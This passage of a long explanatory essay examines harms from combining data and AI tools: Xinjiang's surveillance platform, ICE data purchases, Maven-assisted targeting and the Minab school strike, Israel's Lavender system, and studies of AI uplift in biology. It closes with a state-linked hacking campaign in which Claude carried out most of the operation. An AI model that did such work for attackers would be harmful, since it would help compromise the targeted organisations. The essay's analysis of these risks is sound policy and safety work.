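Several years earlier, the authorities in Xinjiang, the region of western China where most Uyghurs live, built a much harsher system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. Human Rights Watch obtained the phone app that officers used with it, reverse-engineered the app with help from a security company, and published the results in *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019).

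At checkpoints and on home visits, officers entered data into the platform, including details as small as the color of a person's car and their height in centimeters. The system linked everything to the person's national identity card number, a reliable identifier that American agencies have to approximate with names, plates and addresses. It also tracked the movements of people's phones, vehicles and identity cards.

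The platform then flagged departures from what the authorities considered normal, which could include using a phone registered to someone else, using too much electricity, or leaving one's home area without permission. The app sent an officer to question the person. The officer could also check their phone for any of 51 tools considered suspicious, including WhatsApp, and entered the findings for use in the next round of flagging. The app also scored officers on how well they completed these tasks, which probably discouraged them from dismissing flags.

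In one week of June 2017, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang, according to a leaked police bulletin that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in November 2019. Officials sent 15,683 of them, nearly two thirds, to internment camps, which they called "education and training", and placed another 706 in criminal detention. People took part at every stage, as investigators, data collectors and guards.

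In 2020 Human Rights Watch analyzed a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu, a prefecture in the region, and concluded that the platform had flagged the vast majority for lawful, everyday behavior. China's government described the campaign as a response to terrorism and said at the end of 2019 that all the "trainees" had graduated. The UN human rights office found in 2022 that the detentions might amount to crimes against humanity. Most of the leaked records date from before 2020, so they can't show how police use the platform now.

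ICE's tools resemble the Xinjiang platform in some ways, including the phone app that sends officers toward people who have a statistical connection to something and the pressure to produce numbers. The largest difference is the legal protection available after an arrest, which comes from outside the chain of tools. After her arrest, M-J-M-A- had a lawyer, and a judge made the officers testify and then ordered the agency to change what it was doing.

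### When lawful pieces add up

Each file in a fused system may be legal to hold, but some lawyers argue that combining the files is a further intrusion that the law should judge separately. They call this the mosaic theory because each file, like a tile, reveals little until someone puts it together with the others.

Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, made a similar argument during a contract dispute between his AI company, Anthropic, and the Pentagon. The government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. AI, he wrote, can turn this "scattered, individually innocuous data into a comprehensive picture of any person's life." He supports using the same technology for lawful foreign intelligence, so he objects to the purpose and scale of combining the data rather than the technology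 itself.

The Supreme Court has accepted part of this reasoning. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it held that police need a warrant to make a phone company hand over seven days of location records, because those records reveal so much. It extended the rule to shorter periods in *Chatrie v. United States* (June 2026), since even a brief record can show a visit to a psychiatrist or a political rally.

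In both cases, the government compelled a company to hand over data. Agencies maintain that buying similar location data is different and requires no warrant, which Just Security calls a loophole. US Special Operations Command bought access to location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads.

Defenders of these purchases argue that the data is on sale to anyone, and that it would be odd to bar a detective investigating a murder from buying a file that an advertiser can buy. The Pentagon's technology chief says that law and policy already bar mass surveillance of Americans. In Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem*, Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, says that existing policy on military AI is sufficient. Palantir says that the outside data in ELITE is limited and comes under agreements that permit immigration enforcement.

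Joined data helps solve crimes, as it did after the January 6 attack on the US Capitol. It can also protect innocent people. The plate search might have spared Robert Dillon an arrest if the officer had taken it seriously.

But the comparison with private buyers leaves out the main reason for restricting police, which is that they, unlike advertisers, can arrest people. In most of the crime-solving examples, investigators start with a crime whose place and time they know, and use the records to find out who was there. In Woodburn, officers started with a population and looked for people to arrest. The case for joining records is much stronger for the first kind of search, even when the software and files are identical.

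A practical objection, which is harder to answer, is that if courts judged the steps of an investigation together, nobody could say how many lawful steps add up to an unlawful search, and an officer might not know until a judge ruled years later. For this reason, the law professor Orin Kerr argued in *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (2012) that courts should keep judging each step separately. A rule about buying data would avoid some of this uncertainty, because an officer knows when the agency is buying it. The House of Representatives passed such a rule, the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, in 2024, but the Senate didn't take it up, and similar bills are pending.

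Some of the joined data may also have been shared unlawfully. In February 2026 a federal judge found that the Internal Revenue Service had broken tax law when it gave ICE address information for more than 42,000 people. Once an address is in a joined system, an officer who sees it on a map has no obvious way to tell that it was shared unlawfully.

Congress has regulated the joining of files for decades. The Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act requires agencies that run a "matching program" to sign a formal agreement, and to notify people and let them verify the information before acting against them. Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues point out that it isn't settled whether ELITE counts as a matching program. They found no public record of an agreement between the agencies, and no clear sign that anyone on the map had received a notice.

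## What have military targeting systems shown?

The farmworker ICE misidentified in Woodburn was released the next day, and a judge later made the officers explain their actions. Armies connect similar tools to choose what to bomb, but nobody can reverse a missile strike, so every check on a targeting system has to work before the strike. Palantir, which makes ICE's ELITE, also makes the Maven Smart System, which US forces used to plan their strikes on Iran in 2026.

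### From drone video to a single screen

The Pentagon's Project Maven began in 2017 with one narrow job. Its software sorted through drone footage from the Middle East and picked out possible militant hideouts (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). By December 2017, US forces had deployed Maven's algorithms in Iraq, Syria and Somalia. Google was the first technology partner, and Palantir replaced it after Google withdrew in 2018.

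*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a 2019 raid by US special forces on the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, in the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 meters away, three farm laborers were driving home from an olive press. Most of the American cameras were pointed at the compound, but Maven's software detected the men's vehicle, which the people watching had missed. The ground commander called in an attack that killed two of the men and blew off the right arm of the third, Barakat.

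The detector correctly identified a vehicle but could not identify whether the people inside were fighters, so a commander had to judge that during a raid. The military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review.

The detector is now one part of the Maven Smart System, which combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other intelligence into one picture of the battlefield. The system works out which unit is best placed to attack each target and proposes a route and weapons. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that commanders once had to consult "eight or nine systems" and can now go from identifying a target to attacking it within one.

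In late 2024 Maven gained a general-purpose model, Anthropic's Claude. Commanders can ask the system to list sites such as radar stations or missile batteries and rank them by importance. Accounts differ on how much of this Claude does. Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* (2026), a republished New York Times report, describes a model that helps officers find points of interest but doesn't directly create targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war.

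Several people have jobs in this chain:

| Stage | What the software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Detects objects such as vehicles in images | Decide where to look and what a detection means |
| Keeping records | Stores possible targets in a database | Enter, classify and update each site |
| Listing | Suggests targets, gives coordinates and ranks them | Set the criteria and nominate targets |
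| Reviewing | Compares images for changes, if someone asks | Check the intelligence and the legal case |
| Matching | Proposes a unit, a weapon and a route | Choose a plan |
| Approving | Displays the target and the plan | Authorize the strike, usually at three-star rank |
| Assessing | Reads damage reports and lists new targets | Work out what the strike hit |

Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command and ran the campaign, said that people "will always make final decisions on what to shoot." Nothing in the reporting contradicts this, but people no longer have to transfer each result from one system to the next. Transferring results by hand was slow, though it meant that several officers saw the information and any of them might have noticed something odd.

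### A thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. According to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Maven helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. A single team checking 1,000 targets one after another in that time would have about 86 seconds for each.

No army works like that, because it can have many teams and start earlier. In Albergotti (2026), *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, former military officials say that reviewers look over this kind of target in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. The time available per target therefore depends on how many teams there are and when they begin:

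| Teams working around the clock | During the 24 hours only | Starting 48 hours earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86 seconds | 4 minutes |
| 10 | 14 minutes | 43 minutes |
| 50 | 72 minutes | 3.6 hours |

Most of the work also happens long before that. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) reports that the Israeli military described "thousands of hours" that the two countries spent identifying sites and building target lists. Five thousand hours would be five hours for each of the first 1,000 targets, although the lists were much longer. So 86 seconds is a bad estimate of how long people thought about a target.

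A target file prepared early can be out of date by the time it is used. Three people familiar with the vetting process told the Post that older targets may not have been rechecked because the operation was so fast and so large. Planners also added hundreds of locations in the last few weeks.

By the start of the war, Central Command's team for reducing harm to civilians had one member, so the top row of the table is close to accurate for that job.

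### The school in Minab

That first morning, US forces hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. The school stood beside a Revolutionary Guard naval base, in a building that had once been part of the base. Between 2013 and 2016, a fence went up between the two, and the school got its own entrances. Satellite images later showed a sports field painted on the asphalt, and blue and pink walls.

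When teachers heard that bombs were falling on Tehran, they called parents to collect their children. One father left with his ten-year-old son and heard the explosions ten minutes later. AP reports that Airwars, a British group that investigates civilian deaths in war, has identified 157 of the dead by name. They include 123 children, all 13 or younger, 26 school staff, and five parents. Iranian state media give a higher toll.

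The United States keeps a database of possible targets. Each site has a number and an agency responsible for keeping its entry current. The Defense Intelligence Agency's entry labeled the school building a military target, and officers at Central Command used that data to create the strike coordinates.

The military already had the correct information. In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital tool, but the tool wasn't linked to the target database, so the note never reached the commanders. The Decoder, summarizing a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that at least two intelligence databases have never been linked to the target database. The main target database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual data entry, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

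People reviewed the building several more times without updating the entry. The images they used for the strike were about seven years old, according to the New York Times. They might not have needed newer images to identify the school, because the play area had been visible on Google Earth since 2017 and the school appeared in a search of Iranian business listings.

The target-development software also showed alerts when intelligence was out of date and needed rechecking. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report that senior officials ignored these alerts. In Cohen, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, two sources say that the commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency" because they were rushing to supply targets for the start of the war.

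Target vetting is an optional procedure that checks whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. It remains unclear whether anyone at Central Command requested vetting.

Most of the people whose job was to look for schools were already gone. Congress had created a Pentagon office for protecting civilians in late 2022, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut it drastically. Wes Bryant, who worked there, told AP that the cuts ended its work on updating the "no-strike lists" of schools, hospitals and places of worship, which were known to be out of date. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a newsletter hostile to the administration, summarizes a Bloomberg investigation, which found that the Pentagon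 cut its civilian-harm staff by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people. Central Command's team went from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site.

So the fact that this was a school, or at least a reason to check, was available in several places:

| Where | What it offered | Why it didn't help |
|---|---|---|
| The analyst's tool | A note from 2019 about the changes | It had no link to the target database |
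| Newer images and the open internet | A playground, a listing for the school | Reviewers relied on older images |
| The target software | A warning that the intelligence was old | Commanders reportedly bypassed it |
| The no-strike list | A place to record protected buildings | The office had stopped updating it |

Many of the harms described earlier came from joining information. Sweeney put names to medical diagnoses by matching two files, and ICE officers found a van by matching a license plate to a target list. People can also die when information isn't joined. In Minab, matching an analyst's note to a target number could have taken a school off the list of military targets.

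A link to the note might still not have been enough, because somebody would also have needed the time and the inclination to use it. The targeting software showed its users warnings about old intelligence, and the commanders reportedly went ahead anyway.

### Whose mistake was it?

In the first weeks, officials mostly blamed people. Investigators had considered whether an AI model or another data-processing program caused the error, and they told The New York Times that this was unlikely. The newspaper compared the error to the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, which killed three people and did not involve AI. The CIA had used outdated maps and wrongly concluded that the building was the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, and military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site.

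Albergotti, writing for Semafor in March 2026, went further, arguing that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake. Human analysts either missed changes in satellite pictures that software could have found or failed to enter what they knew into the database. The school had probably been on a target list for years, since before anyone could have asked Maven or Claude about it.

That argument explains how the error got into the system better than why it stayed there. By Albergotti's own account, software would compare old and new images if a reviewer noticed an anomaly and asked for a closer look. But a reviewer with only old images would have seen an ordinary military compound and had no reason to ask for the comparison that could have found the change.

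In September, Bloomberg published an account based on information from officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarizes the account as describing a cascade of preventable failures, including overreliance on AI. Maven had cut the time staff needed to build and check target lists from hours to minutes. Some people at Central Command expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence about a site, but it didn't do so for Minab.

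Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies," and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The first claim is reasonable, since government agencies maintain the database. But if some users thought Maven was checking the intelligence and Palantir didn't, those users were relying on a check that nobody was making. The makers of the glasses and the face search engine in I-XRAY left a similar gap, since each answered only for its own product.

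After the strike, Palantir added a feature that rechecks the underlying intelligence for inconsistencies that people missed. This suggests that the check was feasible and that nobody had asked for it in time, though it doesn't prove that the earlier version was defective.

I give the old record the most weight, because without it there would have been no strike on the school, with or without Maven. The later account also matters, because an army can't easily strike 1,000 targets in a day without AI, even though it can make the Belgrade mistake without it. Sources said the warnings were bypassed in the hurry to fill that list. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, compares Minab with two earlier American strikes in Afghanistan, which killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015 and ten civilians in 2021. Both accounts are consistent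 with blaming the Pentagon, which chose the pace, the staffing and the software.

A dispute over how the site was selected could change this assessment. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the site. A former defense official had told The Washington Post in March that it would be surprising if the site wasn't already on a list. Both could be true if Maven picked the site out of the old database and moved it up the ranking. David Petraeus, a retired general, believes that a person made the final decision. Even if he is right, that reveals little about how much the person knew. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told a congressional hearing that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control" (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than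 humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

The Pentagon could settle much of this by publishing the findings of its inquiry, but it had not done so by November 26, 2026. The officer in charge submitted the findings to Central Command in April. In May, Cooper said the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). In October, Hegseth's advisers reportedly told staff that the findings would stay private until at least after the November 3 midterm elections (Crust News, *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms*, 2026). Nearly everything known about the causes therefore comes from anonymous officials, some of whom may be protecting their own agencies.

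### Lavender, the Gospel and "Where's Daddy?"

Israel had connected targeting tools in a similar way before the Iran war. The most serious allegations about its use of them concern lists of people. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* notes that Israel has for years used systems called Gospel and Lavender to combine intelligence and recommend targets. The most detailed public account of these systems is Yuval Abraham's *'Lavender'*, published in April 2024 by +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news site. Abraham interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza.

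By their account, each tool had a limited job. The Gospel recommended buildings. Lavender used surveillance data to give nearly everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. "Where's Daddy?" tracked people on the resulting list and alerted officers when one of them entered the family home. Lavender supplied a reason for an attack and the tracker supplied a time and place, so officers using both knew when a suspected militant was at home, often with his family.

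At its peak, the officers said, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The army had checked a sample of several hundred by hand and found that about 90% were correct, which it considered good enough for wide use. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people would have been listed by mistake. These could include police officers, relatives of militants, or people who shared a militant's name and nickname. Shared names cause the same kind of mix-up when an agency joins files on name and birth date.

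The figure of 37,000 also depends on the chosen threshold, as face search results do. Officers told Abraham that commanders kept pressing for more targets. A 90% result from one sample doesn't show how accurate the list was after someone changed the threshold.

One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each person before authorizing a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. At that speed, one reviewer could get through all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or less than nine days without a break. Because the officers assumed militants were men, this check could reveal that Lavender had marked a woman by mistake, but not that it had wrongly marked a policeman or a man who shared a militant's name.

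The tracker also relied on stale data, though it was hours old instead of years old. Sometimes the man left between the alert and the bombing, and the strike killed his family but not him. Two of the officers said that in the first weeks of the war the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant.

The Israeli military denied most of this. It said that it doesn't use an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one, and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It said its analysts must examine each target independently to check that it meets the legal requirements. It also rejected the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

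An outsider cannot easily decide between six anonymous officers and an official statement. Both describe software that combines intelligence about people, and both say an analyst is supposed to check the result. They disagree about whether the software's output amounted to a decision and whether analysts actually checked it. A rule requiring independent examination doesn't prove that they did. Many police officers in the United States arrested people on a face match alone even though their departments had written rules against it.

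### Did civilian deaths change when Maven arrived in Somalia?

We would need to compare many strikes with and without these systems, not just examine individual cases, to learn whether they make strikes more or less dangerous for civilians overall. Shabibi's article, which Airwars published with The Intercept in November 2026, attempts a similar comparison for Somalia. US forces had been conducting raids and drone strikes there for more than a decade when Maven arrived at Baledogle Airbase in December 2017.

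Somalia was an early place to test the technology. Developers first trained Maven's models on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country. Colin Carroll, who led the work of fitting Maven into operations, called Somalia "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American conflicts.

The analysis finds that civilian harm rose after Maven arrived, and it finds no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. Supporters of military AI often promise both, so the lack of visible improvement counts against their claims. The rise in civilian harm is much weaker evidence that Maven was the cause.

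The rules for American strikes also changed in 2017. In March, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump declared parts of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which gave commanders more freedom to strike without approval from Washington. Later that year, his administration loosened its general rules for drone strikes. American strikes in Somalia became more frequent, and more strikes under looser rules could kill more civilians even without new software.

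Counting deaths per strike would account for the higher number of strikes but not for the looser rules, which could also make each strike riskier. A better study would compare strikes with and without Maven from the same months and under the same rules. Outsiders can't make that comparison because the military keeps secret how many strikes Maven's algorithms aided. An early detector in Somalia is also a poor guide to the system used to plan strikes on Iran eight years later, which had a language model and many more sources of data.

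### Could the same systems protect civilians?

There is a good case that software could have helped prevent the errors in Minab, since most of them involved tasks that computers do well. Software can compare this year's satellite images with those on file for every target on a list, without waiting for someone to become suspicious. It can also look up each set of coordinates on a public map and flag anything that resembles a school for a person to review. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that they want automatic checks like these and better links between the databases.

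Faster systems have already protected some people. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who heads Air Force Special Operations Command, credits AI with cutting the time it takes to get a threat warning to an aircrew from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. But the American military had an obvious reason to build that tool for its own crews. Larry Lewis, who has advised the Pentagon and the State Department on reducing civilian harm, told Newsweek that militaries rarely ask for features that protect civilians, "so they don't get them."

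Albergotti compares military AI to self-driving cars, which cause some horrific accidents but fewer than human drivers do. The comparison works for the error rate but leaves out the number of strikes, as Albergotti partly acknowledges. Better software could let an army make ten times as many strikes, whereas people don't usually drive ten times as far because their car has become safer. If an army makes 100 strikes and 2% hit the wrong place, it makes two mistakes. If better software halves the error rate but lets the army make 1,000 strikes, it makes ten mistakes.

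Whether strikes increase depends on what commanders want from the system. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told Newsweek that armies mainly use these tools to produce as many valuable targets as possible, and that leaders have confused speed and scale with winning. By July 2026, Cooper was reportedly telling Washington that the target list for Iran was mostly exhausted, but the war was still going on in November.

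Retired Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran Project Maven in its early years, says the hardest part has always been supplying it with current and accurate data. He says targeting declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it. Automatic checks would help with this shortage, but someone would still have to update the record and investigate what the software flags.

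Lewis thinks it matters less whether a human or a machine makes a decision than whether anyone examines the result afterwards. After the Minab strike, the military completed two quick stages of damage assessment within a week. The third stage, in which analysts review all the intelligence about a strike, had not begun by early July. CNN's sources called that delay unprecedented for such a notable strike. A US official replied that the separate investigation was meant to replace the third stage. But according to CNN's sources, Central Command restricted the investigators' findings to a handful of officers, so commanders still choosing targets in Iran couldn't use them. Meanwhile, Maven could process the damage reports from a strike and produce a new list of targets within minutes.

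## How much does combining tools help someone who intends mass harm?

Everyone involved in the Minab strike was supposed to keep schools off the target list, so a careful officer might have prevented it. But when the person connecting the tools wants to cause harm, that person chooses the tools, translates between them, reviews the results and acts on them, so careful review only makes the attack more likely to succeed. Human mediation then protects people only if somebody else in the chain can notice and refuse, such as the company that runs the AI model or a supplier of laboratory materials.

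It is hard to measure how much an attacker would gain from combining tools. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that researchers who test AI on real weapons work could break national laws or weapons treaties. They usually test it on harmless tasks that need similar skills instead, and governments often classify the more direct evidence.

### A workflow that tests and repeats

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of what can go wrong when AI systems interact, warns that narrow systems working together might design dangerous compounds far beyond the abilities of each system alone. For example, one system could plan research, another could predict the properties of molecules, and a third could synthesize new chemicals. Together they could form an automated workflow that proposes a compound, tests it and uses the result to propose a better one.

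It compares this to a known machine learning method in which one program picks actions without looking far ahead, another only scores them, and the pair can learn to plan long term.

The theorem on safe sets described earlier shows that approving the three systems one at a time cannot rule out such a workflow. But the survey describes the workflow only as a possibility, and calls discussion of such effects among advanced AI agents "necessarily quite speculative." *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) reports an early experiment in which a pair of models succeeded on one test task 43% of the time, while neither model alone exceeded about 3%.

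Testing a compound takes longer than proposing one, which limits how much software can speed up the workflow. If software almost instantly does work that used to take a share *a* of a job's time, the job goes 1/(1 − *a*) times as fast. Suppose one round takes a day of planning and 29 days of laboratory work. Automating the planning, where *a* is 1/30, makes the round only about 3% faster. Software would help much more if its proposals were good enough to cut the number of rounds from ten to five, because that would save laboratory time too.

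The software saves rounds only if it chooses the next experiment well. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave five AI agents the records behind 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics, and asked what the laboratory should do next. The two best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the criteria. The researchers based these criteria on what the laboratory had decided, so the scores may undervalue good ideas that the laboratory didn't have. The agents interpreted past experiments well, and one-sentence hints showed that they had relevant knowledge they weren't using. For now, an automated loop would probably waste many of its rounds unless someone with experience guided it.

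### What each kind of tool adds in biology

Biological design tools are models trained on biological data, such as gene and protein sequences. They can predict how a change to a protein would affect it, or propose a new one. Their makers intend them for medicine and research. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined.

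The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study that rated 23% of the highest-performing tools as having high potential for misuse. Of those, 61.5% were fully open source, so about one in seven of the top tools were both. Another survey found safeguards of any kind in only 3% of 375 biological tools.

General-purpose models can explain the science, plan experiments and suggest why one failed. They can also do some of the work that the ranger did in the lynx chain. Many biological tools are hard to use because someone has to choose the right tool, prepare its input and interpret its output. A language model can help with all of this, even if it adds no new biological knowledge.

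*Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, distinguishes two dangers of combining AI agents with biological tools. The combination could let people with less training use capabilities that already exist, and it could help experts make something more harmful than they could before. A single safeguard may not address both dangers, because experts already have much of the knowledge that a model might refuse to give a beginner.

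*Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organization RAND, tested the first steps of such a combination. Agents based on seven language models had to pick the right biological tool for a stated function. Many scored at or near 80%, but all did worse when the question described a realistic project and they had to work out which function the project needed.

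The agents could also operate the two tools in RAND's case studies, though most did so unreliably. They often failed because they mishandled data or made mistakes when working alone. Giving them more biological detail didn't consistently help, and Lee and colleagues concluded that even an expert might struggle to predict what information an agent needed.

In *DRYLAB-Bench* (2026), which tests only design work done on a computer, access to specialized tools raised the models' average risk score from 0.359 to 0.475. The gains varied with how well the tools suited the task.

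The most advanced published example of AI design involves viruses that infect bacteria, not people. According to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, researchers used AI to generate thousands of candidate genomes, made and tested nearly 300, and got 16 working viruses, or about one for every 18 tested. The project needed expert researchers, specially trained models and a lot of laboratory screening, so it is better evidence of what a good laboratory can do with AI than of what a beginner can do.

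### What happened when novices tried

Several studies have compared novices who had AI with novices who had only the internet. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested people on difficult computer-based biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had novices write a plan for laboratory work on viruses. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested 153 novices in a real laboratory over eight weeks in summer 2025.

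| Study | What novices did | Result with AI, compared with the internet alone |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Solved problems on a computer | Accuracy 4.16 times as high (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) |
| UK AI Security Institute | Wrote a laboratory plan | 4.7 times the odds of a feasible plan |
| Hong and colleagues | Completed a core set of laboratory tasks | 5.2% succeeded, against 6.6% |
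| Hong and colleagues | A typical laboratory task, estimated from all the results | About 1.4 times the success rate (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) |

CSIS gives the second result as a 4.7-fold increase in the odds of success, but Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* describes it as making success almost five times more likely. Those are different measures. If 10% of people succeeded without AI, multiplying the odds by 4.7 would raise that to 34%, or 3.4 times as many.

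The participants in the laboratory trial were mostly undergraduates with little or no laboratory experience. Hong and colleagues trained them only in safety and gave them harmless tasks that stood in for making a virus. The 77 people with AI could use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Four of them completed the core tasks, as did five of the 76 people without AI.

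With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. People with AI got further through most of the steps, and 69% of them succeeded on one basic task, compared with 55% of those without it. But both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and people who had AI became less convinced over the eight weeks that it was helping.

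Even in computer-based tasks, the person was often the weak part of the combination. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices with AI beat experts on three of the four tests where the researchers could compare them, but the models alone often did better than the novices using them. An inexperienced operator can be an accidental safeguard by asking the wrong question or throwing away a good answer. That protection weakens when an orchestrator takes over more of the steps between tools. The study had only 57 participants, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

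### Is laboratory skill still the barrier?

Skeptics argue that carrying out an attack has always been harder than knowing what to do. An attacker would still need equipment and regulated materials, and would have to complete long procedures that can fail at any point. AI can explain a procedure without giving the reader the manual skill to perform it or the experience to notice that something has gone wrong, which scientists call tacit knowledge. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT found that even working researchers get less help from AI in the laboratory than elsewhere.

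Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, reply that people overrate this barrier and may feel safer than they are. One of their cases is a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemistry to make an explosive years before modern language models existed. The case is good evidence that determined people can acquire practical skill, but it doesn't show how much AI would have helped him. Chemistry and biology also pose different difficulties.

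A reanalysis of the laboratory trial gives their side better evidence. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026), by RAND and the biosecurity group SecureBio, analyzed the participants' notebooks and conversations with AI. One task began with choices that people could make entirely on a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly, but only 12 of them went on to succeed, so most of the failures seemed to come from poor laboratory skills.

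The notebooks showed that only 29 people used a workable plan in their final attempt. Among them, the success rate was as high as 41%, compared with 21% overall. Many of the others had followed bad advice from the models.

Practical skill still mattered, since 17 of those 29 people failed even with a workable plan. But better models can remove the barrier of bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of the mistakes. Nobody has yet shown how much that would change the results in a real laboratory. According to Transformer, the UK AI Security Institute has also found in internal studies that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI.

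In these trials, the models of mid-2025 helped novices a lot with problems on a computer and by a small, uncertain amount in the laboratory. The results don't support the claim that AI can enable an ordinary person to cause a biological catastrophe. Even at the top of the trial's estimated range for the core tasks, a 2.35-fold improvement, only about 15% of novices would have finished them. The researchers also supplied the laboratory and materials, which an attacker would need to find.

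The trials don't show that the danger is small, either. Hong and colleagues never asked participants to join the steps into one project, which the skeptics say is the hardest part. They also gave participants general-purpose models without connecting them to specialized tools and automated equipment. So we can't infer from their trial how well the workflow in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* would perform.

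A trial with recruited volunteers also can't show whether AI would lead more people to attempt an attack. If twice as many people tried and each had the same chance of success as before, the expected number of successful attacks would double. People with AI started more of the tasks in the laboratory trial, which is a small reason to take this possibility seriously.

Novices may also be the wrong people to study. CSIS describes a threshold of resources that an attacker needs before a harmful act becomes possible. AI adds to those resources, but a novice without a laboratory may still fall far short. A trained scientist with money, equipment and colleagues starts much closer to the threshold, so a little help from AI could be enough. There are far fewer such people, but the case for catastrophic risk is stronger for them than for novices working alone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*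 treats it as unsettled which group gains more.

### Cyberattacks need no laboratory

Cyberattacks are much easier to automate than attacks that require someone to make or test a physical object, because software can carry out most of a cyberattack directly.

In November 2025 Anthropic announced that it had disrupted a spying campaign in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude. The group tried to break into about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The law firm Paul, Weiss' summary, *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, puts the AI's share of the operation at 80 to 90%. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* describes autonomous operations under human supervision, and AI News reports that people supervised only the strategic checkpoints.

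By the earlier formula, an AI that took over 80 to 90% of the work would let the same staff run five to ten times as many operations. That assumes the work the AI did would have taken up a similar share of the staff's time, and that they don't spend the time they save checking its results. The people running this operation still made the important decisions, but their involvement did not protect the targets.

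By September 2026, one headline read *Anthropic says AI now lets lone operators run state-level hacking campaigns* (Riley, 2026). The report behind it, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose the most notable cases and warned that they aren't typical, so they show what some attackers have done but not how often it happens. Only one case, of illicit copying, involved the company's strongest classes of model.

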